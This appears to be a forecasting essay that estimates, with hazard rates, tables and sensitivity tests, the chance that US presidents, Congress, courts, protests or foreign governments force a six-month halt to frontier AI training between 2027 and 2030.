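At least four episodes in 2026 could have led to a binding order: the weakness in Anthropic's Fable model, officials' worries about GPT-5.6, the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's breaches during testing. The Commerce Department issued an order only after the first. If such episodes continue at that pace and a quarter of them lead to orders, there will be about one order a year.

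With the earlier estimates that 5% of orders would stop all of a developer's frontier training and 15% of those stops would last six months, the hazard rate under Trump is

4 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75% a year.

The rate should change on 20 January 2029, when a new president takes office. This estimate assumes an even chance that the new president favours limits on AI. If 10% of orders under such a president would stop training and 25% of those stops would last, the rate would be 2.5% a year. If a president like Trump would keep it at 0.75%, the average is about 1.6%. The 10% and 25% are the least certain numbers, because nobody has yet seen how a president who favours limits would use these powers.

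About 25.5 of the 31 months that count for 2029 fall under Trump and 5.5 under his successor:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^(25.5/12) × (1 − 0.016)^(5.5/12) ≈ 2.3%

### The political calendar

Little on the official calendar for early 2027 threatens training. The deadlines in The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) concern compliance with the White House accord. The independent committee that will judge compliance is due to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz. An executive order Trump signed the same day as the accord imposes no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). It includes a request for officials to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", which a later Congress could use in a stronger law.

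Congress is also unlikely to act without a shock while Trump can veto its bills. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judges that significant safety legislation and global cooperation are both unlikely before a major incident.

The table shows the chance that each route will have caused a halt at one company by the end of each year. Estimates from January 2029 onward include the possibility of a president who might sign a pause. Totals were calculated before rounding.

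| Route | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Congress and the states | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Courts | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Protest | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Other governments, including a US–China agreement | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Simple sum | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Corrected for overlap | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.2% |

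The combined hazard rate is about 1.6% a year until January 2029, about 3.2% in the new president's first months, and about 3.7% in the year after that.

### Why the routes cannot simply be added

A serious accident would make a halt more likely by several routes at once. Suppose that after such an accident, the president has a 6% chance of causing a six-month halt, Congress and the states 4%, the courts 2% and other governments 1%. These add up to 13%, but the sum double-counts cases where more than one of them would halt training, such as when a judge forbids training that a president has already stopped. The estimate from past accidents is a 10% chance of a halt by any means, so adding the routes gives a figure three percentage points too high for each accident.

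At 6% a year, the expected number of serious accidents over 31 months is about 0.155. The excess is therefore 0.155 × 3 percentage points, or about 0.5 points, by the end of 2029. Subtracting this and the small chance of two separate halts reduces the simple sum from 5.4% to 4.8%.

Adding the separate accident estimate of 1.5% as a sixth route would be a bigger mistake, because the other five routes already include nearly all halts caused by accidents. The total would then be 6.9%, which is more than two-fifths too high.

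The 4.8% is also an average of two situations. The chance of a halt by the end of 2029 is about 3% without a serious accident and about 13% with one.

### The estimates

| Year-end | One company: low, central, high | National: low, central, high | Worldwide: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 2027 | 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7% | 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.9% | 0.005%, 0.02%, 0.1% |
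| 2028 | 0.8%, 2.5%, 7% | 0.2%, 0.7%, 2.6% | 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.5% |
| 2029 | 1.6%, 4.8%, 14% | 0.4%, 1.5%, 6% | 0.05%, 0.2%, 1% |
| 2030 | 2.8%, 8.2%, 23% | 0.8%, 3.1%, 12% | 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% |

Action by Congress accounts for more than half of the central estimate for a national halt in 2029. Most of the rest comes from China's government and a possible US–China agreement. An order by a US president to stop every American developer adds less than 0.2 percentage points, assuming it is one-fifteenth as likely as an order against one company. The national and worldwide estimates are not corrected for overlap between routes, because fewer routes lead to halts of that size.

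The low and high columns come from dividing and multiplying the combined hazard rate by three for one company and by four for a national halt. For a worldwide halt, they use the earlier range of a quarter to five times the central figure. Adding up every route's low or high estimate would give a wider range for one company in 2029, from about 1% to 19%, but reaching either end would require every judgment to be wrong in the same direction by its full amount. Some errors should cancel out, but others will not, because the routes share unknowns such as how dangerous the models become and how voters react.

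Carlini (2025) gives a good reason to keep the ranges wide. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, he asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He concluded that the intervals were probably too narrow, though the answers could not yet be graded.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the chance of a one-company halt by the end of 2029 varies when one input changes at a time. With every input at its central value, the chance is 4.8%.

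| Input | Central value | Range tested | Result for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per year | 6% | 2% to 20% | 3.8% to 8.2% |
| Presidential halts that last six months | 15% | 5% to 30% | 3.3% to 7.0% |
| Presidential orders that stop training | 5% | 2% to 10% | 3.5% to 7.0% |
| Serious accidents that lead to a six-month halt | 10% | 3% to 25% | 3.8% to 7.0% |
| Hazard rate for a Chinese developer | 0.3% a year | 0.05% to 1% a year | 4.2% to 6.5% |
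| Presidential orders per year | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3.7% to 5.9% |
| Requests to stop training that judges grant | 2% | 1% to 6% | 4.4% to 6.3% |
| Congress passes a pause in early 2029 | 1% | 0.3% to 3% | 4.5% to 5.6% |
| New president favours limits | 50% | 20% to 80% | 4.3% to 5.3% |

For the three presidential inputs, the test scales the rates under Trump and his successor by the same proportion.

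The estimate depends most on how often serious accidents happen, and experts disagree about that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Many of these risks, including inequality and environmental harm, would not produce a sudden accident that could prompt a halt.

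Two of them might: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of each above 10% even assuming practical countermeasures. If each had exactly a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19% over five years, or about 4% a year. Including smaller disasters, which also count as serious accidents, would raise that figure, and excluding deliberate misuse would lower it. A rate of 6% is therefore compatible with the survey, but its experts are more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers implied about 3.5% a year for a far less deadly threshold.

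The 2028 election has only a limited effect on the 2029 figure, because the new president will have little time to start a halt before 2030.

### Against history and the markets

The historical rate of 1.1% a year gives a 2.8% chance by the end of 2029, a little over half the central estimate. Part of the gap comes from events specific to AI, such as the June order and the Sanders–Casar bill.

The rest may come from the method. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone breaks it into parts. The chain breaks a halt into five routes and several smaller ones, each with a small probability, and it is hard to prove that any of these is too high.

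The estimates here differ most from the markets on international pauses. In early 2025, a market listed beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 5% chance of an international pause being in effect on 1 January 2028. The central estimate here for a completed worldwide halt by the end of 2027 is 0.02%. The market only requires a pause to be under way on that day, while a completed halt must start by July 2027 and bind every leading country. Those stricter conditions might explain a factor of ten. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because traders gain little by correcting a low price in play money.

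Prediction markets on American AI policy cover much more than a halt. In March 2026 traders put the chance of a US law restricting AI by 1 January 2027 at 32%, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* A law banning a single use of language models would have counted. In December 2025 traders put the chance that the US would require emergency shutdown mechanisms for large clusters by 2028 at 33% on Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown*, a very small market. Such a requirement would make a halt easier to carry out but would not order one.

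The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first release by 2030. The American president, Congress and the states together have about a 6% chance of causing a halt at one company by then. The two estimates are consistent if roughly one in eight such restrictions comes with a long halt to training.

### Why 5% may be too low

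The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bad accident could make the public so angry that interfering with training, which officials now try to avoid, would look desirable in itself. He thinks willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater, and he urges supporters of regulation to draft laws in advance. If he is right, the 10% chance that a serious accident leads to a halt is too low, and raising it to 25% would increase the 2029 figure to 7.0%.

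The estimate for Congress leaves out another measure Wiblin suggests, a law that could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Members of both parties dislike the idea that China can steal model weights. The law would force a halt if it stopped current frontier runs and a leading developer needed more than six months to comply. If such a law had a 10% chance of passing in time, a 20% chance of covering all frontier training and a 30% chance of delaying a developer that long, it would add 0.6 percentage points.

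Developers might also resist a halt less than the estimate assumes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. An executive who believes that might not rush to challenge a halt in court. But developers want any rule to bind their rivals too, which a halt at one company would not do.

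Governments could also decide that a pause is in their own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a moratorium becomes a state's best strategy once the expected harm from losing control is high enough relative to the other stakes. It cites the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 as a sign that this risk already influences policy. The institutes are weak evidence, since a government can fund research without being willing to halt training. Tripling the chance that the US and Chinese governments both want a halt would add 0.4 points.

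### Why 5% may be too high

In the ten past stops examined earlier, no national government made private developers halt all new work on a technology for six months. AI has also become more valuable than most of those technologies were. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a two-year international pause from 2028 would immediately cut the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 28%. It estimates that a one-year pause would cause almost as large a fall, because investors would expect tighter regulation afterwards. The author calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and a halt at one company would cost far less. But a politician who expected anything like that loss would look hard for an alternative. The author still thinks a pause is more likely than most people do, and has been betting on one in Manifold markets, including a market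 on a pause of six months or more.

Companies may keep offering that alternative. Dario Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its current delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News. An official who wanted training to stop would then not need to order it.

The estimate for the end of 2030 is 3.4 points higher than the previous year's because it assumes that a new president and Congress will still be able to stop training. Barnett argues that they may not be. A one-in-four chance that governments will have lost that ability by mid-2029 would lower the estimate from 8.2% to about 7.3%. The reduction is probably smaller, because a six-month halt requires control of only the largest data centres.
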